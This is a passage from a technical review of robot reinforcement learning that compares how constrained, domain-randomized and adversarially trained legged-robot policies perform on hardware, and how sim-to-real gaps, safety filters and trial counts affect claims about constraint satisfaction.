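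$$J_C^{\text{real}}(\pi) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[J_C^{\xi}(\pi)\big] \;+\; \frac{\gamma L}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,u)}\big[D_{\xi}(x,u)\big]$$

The real cost is at most the simulated cost plus a term that grows with the sim-to-real gap. The gap $D_\xi(x,u)$ is the Wasserstein distance, the average distance between simulated and real next states when they are paired as closely as possible. The bound averages this gap over the states and actions that occur in simulation.

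The factor in front of the gap magnifies small errors. With γ at 0.99, it is 99 times *L*, so if the error at each step adds only 0.01 to the later cost, the total can rise by 0.99. That is roughly the total cost allowed by a constraint that permits violations in one percent of time steps.

Training makes matters worse because a policy that can earn more reward by using its whole cost budget will do so. As and colleagues construct a small example in which a robot makes one choice and then stays permanently in one of two states. One state yields both reward and cost at every step, and the other yields neither. Suppose the budget allows the robot to end up in the costly state 55 percent of the time. In simulation, a bold action leads there 55 percent of the time and a cautious action 50 percent, but in reality both figures are five points higher. Training picks the bold action, which exceeds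 the budget at 60 percent, although the cautious one would have met it at 55. A better simulator doesn't solve the problem in principle, because a policy that uses the whole budget in simulation will exceed it in reality if the simulator underestimates the cost even slightly.

### Comparing simulators with one another

Nobody can calculate the gap before running the real robot. As and colleagues therefore use a substitute. At every training step, *n* additional simulators with different random parameters compute the next state from the same state and action. The spread of their answers, summed over the components *j* of the state, becomes a penalty:

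$$v(x,u) = \sum_{j} \operatorname{Var}\big(x'_{1,j},\dots,x'_{n,j}\big), \qquad \tilde c(x,u) = c(x,u) + \lambda\, v(x,u)$$

When all four feet are planted, the simulators should produce almost the same result, and the penalty is small. When a foot is about to slip, slightly lower friction can change where the robot ends up, and the penalty rises. The policy must keep the cost, including this penalty, within the original budget, so it learns to avoid situations whose outcome depends on parameters that nobody knows exactly. On three simulated tasks, eight or more simulators were enough to keep the policies within budget, and using up to 128 changed the reward little.

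This penalty makes the robot cautious in a different way than an adversary does. It grows with spread in either direction, even if half of the possible outcomes would help the robot, and it accounts for only one step ahead, whereas an adversary can plan a series of pushes. But the method doesn't use an opponent, so it avoids the problems caused by a badly trained one.

Its weak point is that simulators can agree with one another and all be wrong. If every one of them leaves out the same motor lag, their spread reveals nothing about it. The proof in *SPiDR* handles this with two assumptions: that the real robot's behavior lies within a divergence ε of the average over the randomized simulators, and that the simulators' answers always differ by some minimum amount. With high probability, the gap then satisfies

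$$\max_{\xi} D_{\xi}(x,u) \;\le\; C_1\, v(x,u) + C_2\,\varepsilon + \sqrt{C_3/n} + C_4/n$$

where the four *C*s are constants, up to logarithmic factors in *n*. More simulators shrink the last two terms but leave ε as it was. Thanks to the minimum spread, a large enough weight λ can cover the ε term too. How large it must be depends on ε, and only the real robot can reveal that.

The divergence is also infinite if the real robot can reach a next state that none of the randomized simulators could produce. The proof therefore requires nearly the same condition as the worst-case argument for adversarial training.

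### Ten trials on a quadruped, five on a car

The quadruped was a Unitree Go1, the predecessor of the Go2. It followed commands for forward, sideways and turning speed. Each policy had ten trials, and all policies received the same sequences of commands, whereas a person pulling a rope can't repeat the pulls so exactly. The cost was 1 at any time step when at least one joint was in the outer 25 percent of its range, and 0 otherwise. As and colleagues chose this constraint because large joint movements can make the legs hit each other, and because the robot measures its joint angles accurately without filtering or estimation.

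The race car had to get past three obstacles to reach a goal. Each policy had five trials, and a motion-capture system tracked the car. Hitting an obstacle added the car's kinetic energy at impact to the violation score, and each step outside the arena added 1.

Ordinary domain randomization met the budget in simulation but exceeded it on both robots, "dramatically" according to As and colleagues, while SPiDR stayed within the budget on both. As and colleagues repeated the experiment on the Go1 with a different learning algorithm and got the same result.

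On the Go1, rewards dropped by similar amounts between simulation and hardware for both methods. Judged by this performance gap, the usual measure of transfer, the two methods would have looked about equally good, although only one kept its constraint. On the car, SPiDR also did better at the task itself, because the policies trained with ordinary randomization drove faster and often overshot the goal.

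These trials measure the effect of only one unseen disturbance, the sim-to-real gap. As and colleagues describe no external pushes. A robot recovering from a shove may have to swing a leg out much further than in normal walking, so a low joint cost on an undisturbed robot is weak evidence that the cost would stay low during a recovery.

### What the baselines rule out

On a simulated car, As and colleagues found that policies still exceeded the budget after the randomization range of the throttle parameter was widened from 0.4–0.6 to as much as 0.1–0.9. They tested the policies in a more realistic simulator with tire forces. The result is evidence against wider randomization as a fix, at least for this parameter, and it fits the theory, since a wider range still means averaging over simulators.

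They also tried RAMU on the Go1, an earlier robust method that gives extra weight to bad outcomes when it estimates future rewards and costs. RAMU followed the commands in 12 ± 4.8 percent of trials and fell in the rest, whereas SPiDR completed every trial. Ten trials can't produce a 12 percent success rate, so the figure must pool several training runs. If there were five, as in the other experiments, RAMU succeeded in six of fifty trials.

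RAMU's very poor result on the Go1 mostly reflects its lack of domain randomization. It was trained in a single simulator with fixed parameters, and As and colleagues attribute its falls to this. They add that combining RAMU with domain randomization might improve transfer, but they did not try it. In simulation, where the gap was smaller, RAMU did about as well as SPiDR on four standard tasks. The Go1 result therefore doesn't show that risk-averse training fails on hardware.

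A third baseline is to train with a smaller budget than the real one. On the car, As and colleagues tried simulated budgets of 7.5 and zero. Both reduced violations on the real car, but neither reduced them enough. With the zero budget, the training algorithm failed to converge to a policy that met the budget even in simulation. The result therefore shows that a zero budget is hard to meet, but leaves open whether a policy that met it would have enough slack to stay within the real budget. Kim and colleagues chose a small positive budget for body contact because of the same difficulty.

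There is also an objection in principle to tightening the budget: lowering it by some amount has the same effect as adding a constant penalty to every time step, whatever the robot is doing. That penalty is too high where the simulator is accurate and too low where it isn't. SPiDR's penalty depends on the state, so it can allow fast movement where the simulator is accurate and discourage it elsewhere. This argument seems right, but tests of two budgets on one car are weak evidence for it.

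### A penalty weight tuned on the robot

As and colleagues describe the transfer as zero-shot, meaning that the policy satisfies its constraint on the real system without having interacted with it before. An appendix explains that they chose the penalty weight λ partly by testing on the robot. They first estimate the typical size of *v* in simulation and select a range of weights that make the penalty about as large as the cost. They then start with the largest weight on the real system and reduce it until the measured cost comes close to the budget.

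They answer the obvious complaint by saying that a large initial weight is already safe on the first deployment, and that the later runs are only meant to improve performance. This is a reasonable defense of the first deployment, but the initial weight still has to be large enough, and they choose it using prior knowledge of how faithful the simulator is.

This defense is weaker for the comparison with domain randomization. On the car, As and colleagues tested weights of 0 (ordinary domain randomization), 45, 55, 60 and 65, and singled out 45, the smallest weight above zero, as both safe and good at the task. They therefore adjusted their method's main setting using costs measured on the same car they used for the test, but did not do the same for domain randomization. The closest equivalent for that baseline was the two tightened budgets, which left a wide range untried.

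Reducing the weight until the cost approaches the budget also removes slack, so a policy tuned this way on one floor might well exceed its budget on a more slippery one. For a stricter test of the zero-shot claim, researchers would fix the weight using simulation alone, publish it, and report the cost of the first deployment regardless of the result.

### Joint and torque logs from earlier robots

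Kim and colleagues recorded about 25 minutes of sensor data from their quadruped Raibo on outdoor routes and calculated three of their eleven costs from it. According to As and colleagues, earlier work on constrained walking, including this study, assessed its constraints in simulation, which is true of most of the constraints but not all. Kim and colleagues trained with domain randomization and varied terrain, but without an adversary.

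| Constraint on Raibo | Limit | In simulation | Outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint angle | 0.025 | 0.015 | 0.007 |
| Joint velocity | 0.025 | 0.004 | 0.001 |
| Joint torque | 0.025 | 0.001 | 0.002 |

All three are far below the limit. Two are lower outdoors than in simulation, probably because the ground was easier rather than because of a favorable sim-to-real gap, since the simulated terrains grew harder as the policy improved. The third, torque, doubled outdoors from a very small value.

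Because the twelve joints share the cost equally, an average of 0.007 could mean that all twelve were out of range in 0.7 percent of time steps, or that a single joint was out of range in 8.4 percent of them. The limit of 0.025 would allow one joint to be out of range 30 percent of the time. *SPiDR* assigns the full cost of 1 when any joint is out of range, so the same log could produce a figure up to twelve times as high, and "joint violations" reported by different teams may not be comparable.

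The eight other constraints have no hardware figures because Kim and colleagues checked only what the robot's sensors measure directly. One of the eight, on contact between the ground and any part other than the feet, is the constraint closest to a fall. In training, the constraints applied to a teacher policy, which received the ground's friction and shape from the simulator. The real robot ran a student policy that had learned to copy the teacher from ordinary sensor data. The log supports the claim that the measured constraints carried over both from teacher to student and from simulation to the real robot. Because it covers only one controller, it can't show whether a policy without constraints would have exceeded the limits.

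Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), in *CaT*, logged a constraint on harder ground, also without an adversary. The name is short for constraints as terminations. Their method has no budget. Instead, a violation reduces every reward the policy can still earn, as if the run might end at that moment with probability

$$\delta = \max_i \; p_i \,\min\!\Big(1,\; \frac{c_i^{+}}{c_i^{\max}}\Big)$$

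Here $c_i^{+}$ is the size of the violation of constraint *i*, $c_i^{\max}$ is a running average of the largest recent violations, and $p_i$ sets the maximum penalty. With $p_i$ at 0.25, a violation half as large as the recent maximum gives a δ of 0.125, so all later rewards shrink by an eighth. Chane-Sane and colleagues used a $p_i$ of 1 for knee and torso contact and for hard footfalls, and let it grow from 0.05 to 0.25 for all other constraints, including torque. When $p_i$ was 1 for every constraint, the simulated robot learned nothing, which they attributed to overly strict enforcement hindering exploration.

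Chane-Sane and colleagues tested two versions of a policy on the Solo-12, a light quadruped whose motor torque should not exceed 3 newton-meters. Following the speed command earned a reward in one version and was a constraint in the other. They trained each version four times and gave each trained policy ten attempts at each of four obstacles, for 160 attempts per version. They measured the share of time that at least one joint exceeded the torque limit.

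| Obstacle | Speed as reward: crossed | Time above 3 Nm | Speed as constraint: crossed | Time above 3 Nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stairs, frontal | 100% | 0.08% | 97.5% | 0.5% |
| Stairs, sideways | 42.5% | 0.3% | 85% | 1.8% |
| Slope | 97.5% | 0.3% | 95% | 1.2% |
| Platform | 77.5% | 1.1% | 85% | 3.4% |

Chane-Sane and colleagues say that the policies satisfy the torque constraint. The policies clearly don't satisfy it at every time step, but the violations are brief for a robot climbing a platform about as high as its own body. Violations are most frequent on the platform, where the motors work hardest. An average over easy and hard ground would not show this, nor would 25 minutes of mostly ordinary walking.

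A low violation rate can make a robot that stays put look better than one that does the task, as with the passive defender in the touchdown game. On the sideways stairs, the version with speed as a reward was above the limit only 0.3 percent of the time, but it often did not walk onto the stairs at all. The other version crossed twice as often and spent six times as long above the limit.

With speed as a reward, the robot exceeded the torque limit on the real obstacles for an average of 0.5 percent of the time, the same as in a simulated test. This agreement is a coincidence and doesn't show perfect transfer, because the simulated test took place on flat ground with a policy that had no terrain map. On the real course, a motion-capture system and a known layout supplied the map, so the result doesn't include errors from the robot's own perception.

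Some robots enforce torque limits with an optimizer instead of relying on training. *Whole-Body Constrained Learning for Legged Locomotion via Hierarchical Optimization* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) places one between the policy and the motors of a six-legged robot. The optimizer calculates the torques at every control step and gives joint and torque limits priority over the policy's commanded movements. On such a robot, a log of commanded torques would mainly test the optimizer rather than the policy.

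### Collisions on an oiled floor

None of these cost logs includes a disturbance that the experimenters applied deliberately. Lin, Peng and Bansal (2024), in *One Filter to Deploy Them All*, applied one in trials that counted collisions. They built a safety filter for a Go1 robot whose laser scanner measures distances to obstacles. In a revised version of the paper, they say they didn't rely on constrained reinforcement learning because its assurances typically hold only under the training conditions, so a policy may lose them on a floor it wasn't trained on.

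Their filter models the legged robot as a point with a heading that moves at a commanded speed and turning rate. Anything that makes the real robot move differently counts as a disturbance, including slipping, a clumsy gait or an error in the model. To estimate the disturbance as the robot walks, the filter predicts where the last two seconds of commands should have taken it, then divides the difference between the predicted and actual positions by two seconds. For example, a robot that ends up 0.6 meters to the side of its predicted position has a disturbance of 0.3 m/s. The filter then drops the extremes from a window of these estimates and uses the mean plus two standard deviations as the current bound on the disturbance.

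The filter then assumes that a disturbance of up to this size will act in the worst possible direction. The robot's state consists of only two coordinates and a heading, so a numerical solver can calculate the worst case on a grid of 600,000 points without a learned adversary. Lin and colleagues ran the solver for 1,000 random obstacle layouts with random disturbance bounds, then trained a neural network to reproduce its values from a laser scan and a bound. When the predicted value falls to 0.49 meters or less, the filter replaces the planner's command with the closest one it calculates to be safe. They chose that margin because the network overestimated the value by more than 0.49 meters in at most one percent of validation cases.

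Lin and colleagues had a physical Go1 walk through a maze of walls and round obstacles, first on a normal floor and then with an oil-soaked tarp just before the first obstacle. They tested five controllers ten times in each condition, with and without the filter.

| Controller on the Go1 | Collisions, normal floor: no filter | With filter | Collisions, oiled floor: no filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
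| Single learned policy for steering and walking | 1/10 | 0/10 | 9/10 | 1/10 |
| Obstacle-avoiding planner, learned gait | 5/10 | 1/10 | 9/10 | 2/10 |
| Planner that ignores obstacles, learned gait | 10/10 | 0/10 | 10/10 | 2/10 |
| Obstacle-avoiding planner, maker's gait | 5/10 | 0/10 | 10/10 | 1/10 |
| Planner that ignores obstacles, maker's gait | 10/10 | 0/10 | 10/10 | 3/10 |
| Total | 31/50 | 1/50 | 48/50 | 9/50 |

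With the filter, three of the 100 runs ended in a timeout, so the robot did not avoid collisions by standing still. The totals without a filter exaggerate the filter's benefit, because two of the five controllers head straight for the goal regardless of obstacles. A better comparison is the filter from an earlier system, Agile But Safe, which its designers trained specifically for the first controller in the table. On the normal floor, it had one collision in ten runs, about the same as the new filter. On the oil, it had eight collisions in ten runs and the new filter had one, which is a large difference even with so few runs.

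Judging by the results, the oil was almost certainly an unseen disturbance for the walking controllers. It was also a different kind of disturbance for the filter, whose model contains no friction. But the filter measures only the effect on the robot's motion, and its training covered position errors of up to 1 m/s. As long as the slip stays below that speed, the filter has trained for its effect. Training against an adversary that pushes a simulated torso also assumes that disturbances with the same effect on motion are equivalent, but doesn't check this on the real robot.

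The bound rises only after the robot has begun to slip, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge that a failure can happen before the filter has adapted. A tarp right in front of an obstacle is a severe test of this delay, which may explain some of the nine collisions, but the trials don't separate it from other causes such as errors in the network. Lin and colleagues also didn't run the filter on hardware without its disturbance estimate. In simulation, the full filter had collisions in at most 9 percent of runs with each of three controllers, and removing the estimate raised this to between 22 and 79 percent.

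Lin and colleagues also kicked the robot while it stood on a slippery floor, and it turned away from the obstacle. They demonstrated this without measuring the force or reporting a count. The filter would not have prevented a fall, because it models the robot as a point with a heading, which cannot tip over. It enforces one constraint, and the walking controller handles balance.

How much does a poor walking controller matter? Rabiei, Mishra and Paternain (2026), in *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems*, answer this in theory for a policy trained on a simplified model, whose commands a low-level controller then has to follow. They train with a Lagrangian constraint and no learned adversary. If the policy leaves the safe region in the simplified model with probability at most *p*, then on the full system

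$$\Pr(\text{safe for the whole run}) \;\ge\; 1 - p - \frac{K}{1-\alpha}\,\big(e_0 + \beta B\big)$$

Here $e_0$ is the initial tracking error, α is the fraction of the error that remains after each step, β measures how much error a change of command creates, *B* is the total change of commands over the run, and *K* is the sensitivity of the motion to tracking errors. The bound resembles the one in *SPiDR*, which also combines a simulated quantity with a penalty for the mismatch. But it covers the probability of a completely safe run rather than an average cost, which makes it a stricter guarantee. It also weakens with time, because *B* grows as long as the commands keep changing. On a long mission the right-hand side can fall below zero, and the bound then guarantees nothing.

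### The combination nobody in this group tested

| Study | Robot | Constraint measured on hardware | Adversary in training | Hardware data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As and colleagues | Go1 | Any joint in the outer 25% of its range | None | 10 trials per policy |
| As and colleagues | Race car | Obstacle hits, leaving the arena | None | 5 trials per policy |
| Kim and colleagues | Raibo | Joint angle, velocity and torque | None | About 25 minutes |
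| Chane-Sane and colleagues | Solo-12 | Torque above 3 Nm | None | 160 attempts per version |
| Lin and colleagues | Go1 | Collisions | Worst case from a solver, not learned | 10 trials per controller and floor |

None of these studies or the pull-test studies combines a Lagrangian constraint, a learned disturbance adversary and a count of cost on hardware. Nguyen and colleagues used a learned adversary and a real robot, but they defined the constraint as a failure set and counted falls under pulling. Wu and colleagues' Lagrangian policy comes closer, but its hardware rounds were scored only as safe or unsafe, so there is no cost to compare with the budget.

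Algorithms that learn an adversary policy for constrained problems already exist, including a 2024 method by David Bossens that As and colleagues cite. Violations are also easy to count, because the joint-limit count used on the Go1 needs only the joint angles that the robot already measures. A team with a rope and a force gauge could log this count during every pull, for one policy trained against an adversary and another trained with randomization under the same budget. The log would show whether a robot that survives a 50 N pull stays within the joint limits its designers set.

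## Legged robots trained with adversarial pushes and scored by falls or tracking

Several groups have trained walking robots against a learned adversary without setting any constraints the robot must satisfy. Their rewards at most penalize joint-limit violations and collisions, and training can trade those penalties against speed. In hardware tests, these groups record whether the robot fell, whether it crossed a stretch of terrain, or how closely it followed its commands.

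Falls are a partial measure of constraint violations. A fall breaks any sensible rule about body contact, so the number of runs that broke the rule is at least the number of falls. It could be higher, because a robot can scrape its knees on every stair and still reach the top. Tracking error, like the performance gap, doesn't measure constraint violations at all.

### A limit on the cost per newton

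Long, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Learning H-Infinity Locomotion Control*, come closest to offering a guarantee. They borrow from H-infinity control, a branch of control theory that judges a controller by the largest ratio of error to disturbance that any disturbance can produce. Their adversary, the disturber, reads the robot's state and chooses the direction and strength of a force. The cost *C* at each step is the task reward that the robot missed, meaning the best possible reward for speed, posture and body height minus the reward it got. Training looks for a policy that satisfies

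$$\sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[C(x_t)\big] \;<\; \eta \sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert w_t \rVert\big]$$

where η is the cost allowed per newton of force. The disturber maximizes $C - \eta\lVert w\rVert$, so it pays for every newton, and a hard push is worthwhile only if it does enough damage. The walking policy maximizes its usual reward subject to the ratio, with a Lagrangian penalty for exceeding it.

Keeping the ratio at every single step would be impractical, so Long and colleagues let the policy borrow from the future:

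$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,\eta\lVert w_t\rVert - C(x_t) + V(x_t) - V(x_{t+1})\,\big] > 0$$

Here *V* is the predicted future cost. A quick sidestep may greatly reduce the tracking reward now, but it passes if it leaves the robot in a much better position.

The method resembles training with a cost budget, but it doesn't enforce a constraint. Suppose η is 0.01, the cost per step lies between 0 and 1, and a robot walks for 1,000 steps under a steady push of 50 N. The total cost must stay below 0.01 × 50 × 1,000, or 500.

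| Robot | Total cost | Cost per newton | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walks unsteadily to the end | 0.3 × 1,000 = 300 | 0.0060 | No violation |
| Walks well, falls after 800 steps | 0.1 × 800 + 1 × 200 = 280 | 0.0056 | Fall |
| Walks with one knee against its stop | 0.2 × 1,000 = 200 | 0.0040 | Joint limit broken at every step |

All three robots meet the requirement, and the only one without a violation has the worst ratio. If the simulator ended the run at the fall, the second robot's ratio would drop to 0.002, because the steps on the ground would no longer count. The knee adds nothing to the cost because the cost doesn't include joint angles. Long and colleagues put the robot's physical limits in a separate group of auxiliary rewards, which the ratio doesn't include.

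Making the cost measure violations instead would help only partly, because the number allowed would still grow with the push. A robot pushed with 100 N could break its joint limits twice as often as one pushed with 50 N. A cost budget stays the same however hard the push is, and a failure set allows no violations at all.

The limit on the ratio also fails when pushes are very weak, because even an undisturbed robot tracks its commands imperfectly and so has a cost above zero when the force is zero. With an ordinary error of 0.1 per step and η at 0.01, the average force has to exceed 10 N before the inequality can hold. The mathematical guarantee also requires a version of the inequality to hold in every state that the policy visits. Training enforces it only on average over a batch of steps, so the theorem doesn't automatically cover the trained network.

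### Simulated falls and real kicks

Long and colleagues capped the disturber's force at 100 N. They trained their baseline with random forces whose maximum rose gradually to the same limit. They compared the policies in simulation on slopes, stairs and uneven blocks, with 32 runs per test.

Under random forces of up to 100 N, the adversarially trained policy tracked its commands about as well as the baseline on slopes and better on other terrain. It also recovered better from half-second shoves of 150 N applied every four seconds. In the hardest test, Long and colleagues froze each policy and trained a new attacker against it. The baseline failed at the first encounter, while the adversarially trained policy withstood many attacks.

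A policy trained with the disturber but without the ratio failed immediately on all three kinds of ground, even under random forces. The baseline withstood those forces, so in this setup training with an unrestrained adversary was worse than training with none. Regardless of the guarantee, the ratio seems valuable mainly because it keeps training stable.

Long and colleagues counted falls in one simulated task, in which a four-legged robot walks on its hind legs. They compared an adversarially trained policy with a baseline, both trained with forces of at most 50 N. In the test, a force of 100 to 150 N, two to three times the training maximum, pushed the robot for 0.2 seconds every five seconds. The adversarially trained policy fell much less often than the baseline. This is decent evidence about unseen disturbances of the same kind, but only in simulation.

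The hardware results are all demonstrations. A Unitree Aliengo quadruped climbed stairs and platforms, crossed slippery surfaces, and stayed up while people kicked it or pulled its trunk and legs. A smaller Unitree A1 stood on its hind legs while heavy objects and random pushes struck it. Long and colleagues give no forces or number of attempts, and they report no baseline results on the real robots. The pictures show that the policy works on hardware and can keep the robots upright through some shoves, but they don't show whether any shove exceeded the training bound.

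Even a kick's peak force would not be enough to judge how much it disturbs the robot, because the effect also depends on how long the force lasts. A force of 150 N over half a second delivers 75 newton-seconds of momentum. A 500 N kick lasting 0.02 seconds delivers only 10, so it should disturb the robot's motion far less despite having more than three times the peak force.

### An adversary that pays for each attack

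An adversary doesn't have to push at all. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Keep On Going*, trained policies for the Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, against an adversary that falsifies sensor readings and distorts motor commands. Their method, SA2RT (selective adversarial attack for robust training), makes the adversary choose its moments:

$$\max \;\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \hat R(x_t,u_t)\Big] - \lambda \sum_t b_t, \qquad b_t \in \{0,1\}$$

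The switch $b_t$ is 1 when the adversary attacks at step *t*, and λ is the penalty for each attacked step. The attack reward $\hat R$ is high when the robot falls, tilts or lurches. For walking, a fall adds 1 and each attacked step subtracts 0.1, so one fall offsets ten attacked steps. In one simulated example, the adversary did not attack while the robot was on flat ground, but attacked as it was about to step onto the stairs.

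Zhang and colleagues penalized the adversary for attacking because constant attacks produce overly cautious robots. In simulation, policies trained against constant attacks did worse on undisturbed ground than policies trained with domain randomization, at least when the attacks were strong. Too large a penalty also hurt, since the adversary then attacked too rarely for the robot to learn much.

In an extended version of the paper, *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots* (2025), Zhang and colleagues limit the training adversary to small errors. It can shift each joint reading by up to 0.015 radians (just under one degree) and change each motor's torque by up to 5 percent. It can also scale the heights in the robot's terrain map by up to 20 percent and shift them by 2.5 cm. It can't push the body, but it can imitate a knee motor that is up to 5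 percent weak, which a force on the torso generally can't.

The baseline trained with random errors of the same kinds and sizes as the adversary's, which makes it unusually easy to isolate the effect of how the errors are chosen. In simulation, the randomized policies succeeded in 94 percent of runs with random errors and in none with the adversary's errors. The adversarially trained policies succeeded in 97 percent of runs with random errors and 96 percent with the adversary's.

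Both walking policies had to cross five kinds of ground on the real G1. The 2025 paper reports results for 20 trials per terrain, and the 2026 paper describes five groups of ten trials.

| Terrain | Randomized, 2025 | Adversarial, 2025 | Randomized, 2026 | Adversarial, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slopes | 11/20 | 18/20 | 54% | 90% |
| Stairs | 9/20 | 17/20 | 47% | 84% |
| Gravel | 14/20 | 18/20 | 71% | 93% |
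| Sand | 14/20 | 18/20 | 73% | 90% |
| Grass | 16/20 | 19/20 | 82% | 95% |
| All | 64/100 | 90/100 | 65.4% | 90.4% |

The 2026 percentages can't come from the trials the paper describes. Five groups of ten make 50 trials, which can only give even percentages, but half of the ten figures are odd. The groups may have been larger than stated. The slope also went from 30 degrees in the earlier version to 22 in the later one, although the success rates barely changed. The 2025 counts are consistent with their stated number of trials, and the difference between 64 and 90 successes in 100 is too large to attribute to chance.

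Zhang and colleagues describe the gain in success rate as 40 percent, which is a relative increase equal to about 25 percentage points. The adversarially trained robot failed about a quarter as often, and the reduction in failures was fairly similar on all five terrains.

The likely reason involves the terrain map, which the robot builds from laser scans. Thin ridges where two pieces of terrain meet barely show up in it, and the randomized policy often tripped over them while the adversarially trained one didn't. The adversary could only scale and shift the map's heights within its limits, so it couldn't create exactly this kind of error. But a policy that has learned to rely a little less on the map should cope better with both kinds of error.

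Zhang and colleagues also had the G1 perform a two-minute dance. The randomized policy lost its balance after 65 seconds, while the adversarially trained policy finished with a 32 percent lower tracking error. The paper plots one performance per policy, so this result is more like a demonstration than like the terrain counts.

None of these trials included a measured push, and none measured joint-limit violations. The training reward penalizes collisions, footfalls above 400 N and large movements of the hips, waist and arms, but the hardware results don't include those quantities. A policy trained for robustness alone still failed to cross in about one run in ten, and any constraint that forbids falling would need a much lower failure rate.

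### Adversarial forces on a robot that is still learning

A bad adversary can damage a real robot, whereas in simulation it only wastes computing time. In *LiRA*, Kobayashi (2024) trained a quadruped directly on hardware, without a simulator, and an excessive disturbance during debugging tipped the robot over and damaged its frame. LiRA, short for light-robust adversary, is meant to keep the adversary's strength at a level the robot can handle while it learns.

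The forces are virtual. Software makes each leg behave like a spring and damper, and the adversary adds a horizontal force to the leg's measured force. The adversary could add at most 150 N, roughly the robot's weight, while the ordinary background disturbance was about 30 N. At the softest spring setting, 1,000 newtons per meter, adding 150 N shifts the leg's resting position by 15 cm.

The robot learns a model that predicts what will happen next, and uses it to plan. Kobayashi trains two versions of the model, one that knows the adversary's force *w* and one that doesn't, and limits the gap between them:

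$$\ln p(x', r \mid x,u,w) \;-\; \ln p(x', r \mid x,u) \;\le\; \rho$$

With ρ at 1.5, training pulls the adversary back towards the background level if knowing the force makes the observed outcome more than about 4.5 times as likely, averaged on a logarithmic scale. A robot's motion is hard to predict when it is losing its balance, so the adversary tends to ease off near a fall.

This rule limits surprise rather than danger, so a fall that the model predicted perfectly would satisfy it. During training, separate and firmer limits ended a run if the average horizontal position of the four legs was more than about 5 cm off center or the horizontal forces on the legs added up to more than 100 N. A person could also stop a run by hand, which Kobayashi needed to do only a few times.

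Training took 160 runs of up to 30 seconds, or 80 minutes of robot time by its internal clock. The adversary stayed near the background level for the first half, then grew stronger. Kobayashi tested the model after 40 and 80 minutes with repeated virtual forces of about 30 and 150 N, both within the training bound. Against the larger force, the 40-minute model tried to stand still and lost its balance, while the 80-minute model walked in the direction of the force. The return rose from 682 to 703, or 3 percent.

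That comparison doesn't isolate the adversary's effect, because the later model had also trained for twice as long. A fairer control would be 80 minutes of training with background disturbances only. Kobayashi also shows the robot walking along with a person who pulls it in four directions, but doesn't report the forces. This demonstration is still useful, because a virtual force only changes the commands to the legs, while a real pull acts on the whole body.

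When Kobayashi continued training to 120 minutes, the adversary grew more aggressive and the robot failed more often. The automatic adjustment reacted too slowly to restrain the adversary. This is probably the paper's most important result for anyone who wants to use such a method to protect a robot during learning.

### Policies that trained with random disturbances only

In *Learning and Deploying Robust Locomotion Policies with Minimal Dynamics Randomization*, Campanaro, Gangapurwala and colleagues (2024) trained policies without an adversary or any pushes on the body. They had first tried random body forces, but with limits above 5 N the simulated ANYmal C quadruped learned to hop on all four legs at once, so they added random torques at the joints instead. In their preferred version, ERFI-50 (extended random force injection), half of the simulated robots get a new random torque at every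 motor update, and the other half get a constant offset for the whole run, which acts somewhat like an unexpected load.

The training bound for body forces was therefore zero, and the variants Campanaro and colleagues compared had joint-torque limits of 20 to 40 newton-meters. In simulation, they applied forces of up to 150 newtons to the body for three seconds as the robot climbed stairs, with 50 runs at each setting. ERFI-50 did about as well as, and sometimes better than, a standard policy with extensive domain randomization and a learned motor model. On hardware, an A1 recovered after slipping on wet ground and withstood kicks and other sudden blows. An ANYmal C walked with a robot arm on its back that the simulator had not included. These hardware tests are again demonstrations without reported forces or counts.

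*Booster Gym* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is a training framework for the Booster T1 humanoid that includes random kicks and pushes. Its reward penalises joint-limit violations and collisions. The T1 walked forwards and sideways on a 10-degree slope, and the paper also reports that the real robot resists disturbances.

| Study | Disturbance in training | Disturbance on hardware | Measured? |
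|---|---|---|---|
| Long and colleagues | Learned forces up to 100 N (50 N on hind legs) | Kicks, pulls, heavy objects, terrain | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | Learned sensor errors and 5% motor errors | Five terrains, a long dance | Slope and step height only |
| Kobayashi | Learned virtual forces up to 150 N | Virtual forces of about 30 and 150 N, pulls by a person | Virtual forces only |
| Campanaro and colleagues | Random joint torques, no body force | Kicks, sudden blows, an added arm | No |
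| Wang and colleagues | Random kicks and pushes | Walking on a 10-degree slope | Slope angle |

Surviving a kick is thus weak evidence for adversarial training, since robots trained without an adversary survive kicks too. Of these five studies, only the one by Zhang and colleagues compares policies trained with and without an adversary on the same robot and gives counts, and its result clearly favors adversarial training. However, its adversarial training starts from an already trained policy, so some of the gain could come from extra training if the baseline had less. The maximum-force comparison by Nguyen and colleagues also favors adversarial training, at least for the trained controller alone. Together, the two studies reasonably support the claim that a learned adversary helps on hardware, though they used very different disturbances and neither tested a policy with a cost budget.

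Choosing the right kind of disturbance may matter as much as choosing the worst one. In *Bridge the Gap*, Stasica, Bick and colleagues walked a Unitree Go2 across a 13-meter bridge that bounces about twice a second. They had trained some policies on a simulated bouncing bridge and others on rigid ground, all with random pushes on the trunk and no adversary. The simulated bridge moved at 0.75 to 7.5 cycles per second, with acceleration below that of gravity. The rigid-ground policies had trained with pushes but not with moving ground, so the real bridge was a new kind of disturbance for them.

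Each policy made eight passes over the moving bridge and eight over the still one. Stasica and colleagues left out the pace gait because it was so unstable that the robot might have fallen off and damaged itself, so a count of falls would have excluded the policies most likely to fall. An operator also steered the robot back whenever it drifted sideways. In simulation, a rigid-ground policy drifted fast enough to carry the robot off the bridge in under ten seconds.

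On the moving bridge, average foot forces were highest for the rigid-ground policies and lowest for policies trained on the moving bridge with a reward for keeping a constant height above its surface. Stasica and colleagues trained each policy only once, so the ranking is tentative. Still, policies that all get across can load their legs quite differently, and a constraint on contact force would reveal differences that a record of successful crossings misses.

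## Quadrotor flights in wind and robot-arm trials against an opponent

A quadrotor uses the same four rotors to carry its weight and to resist gusts, and it can't crouch and plant its feet as a quadruped can, so wind is an obvious test for adversarial training. Few groups have flown a policy that they trained against a learned adversary, and the evidence for robot arms is just as limited. In the two clearest cases, a racing quadrotor and a three-fingered robot claw, the developers measured tracking error and task success but did not count constraint violations.

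### An inequality that restrains both players

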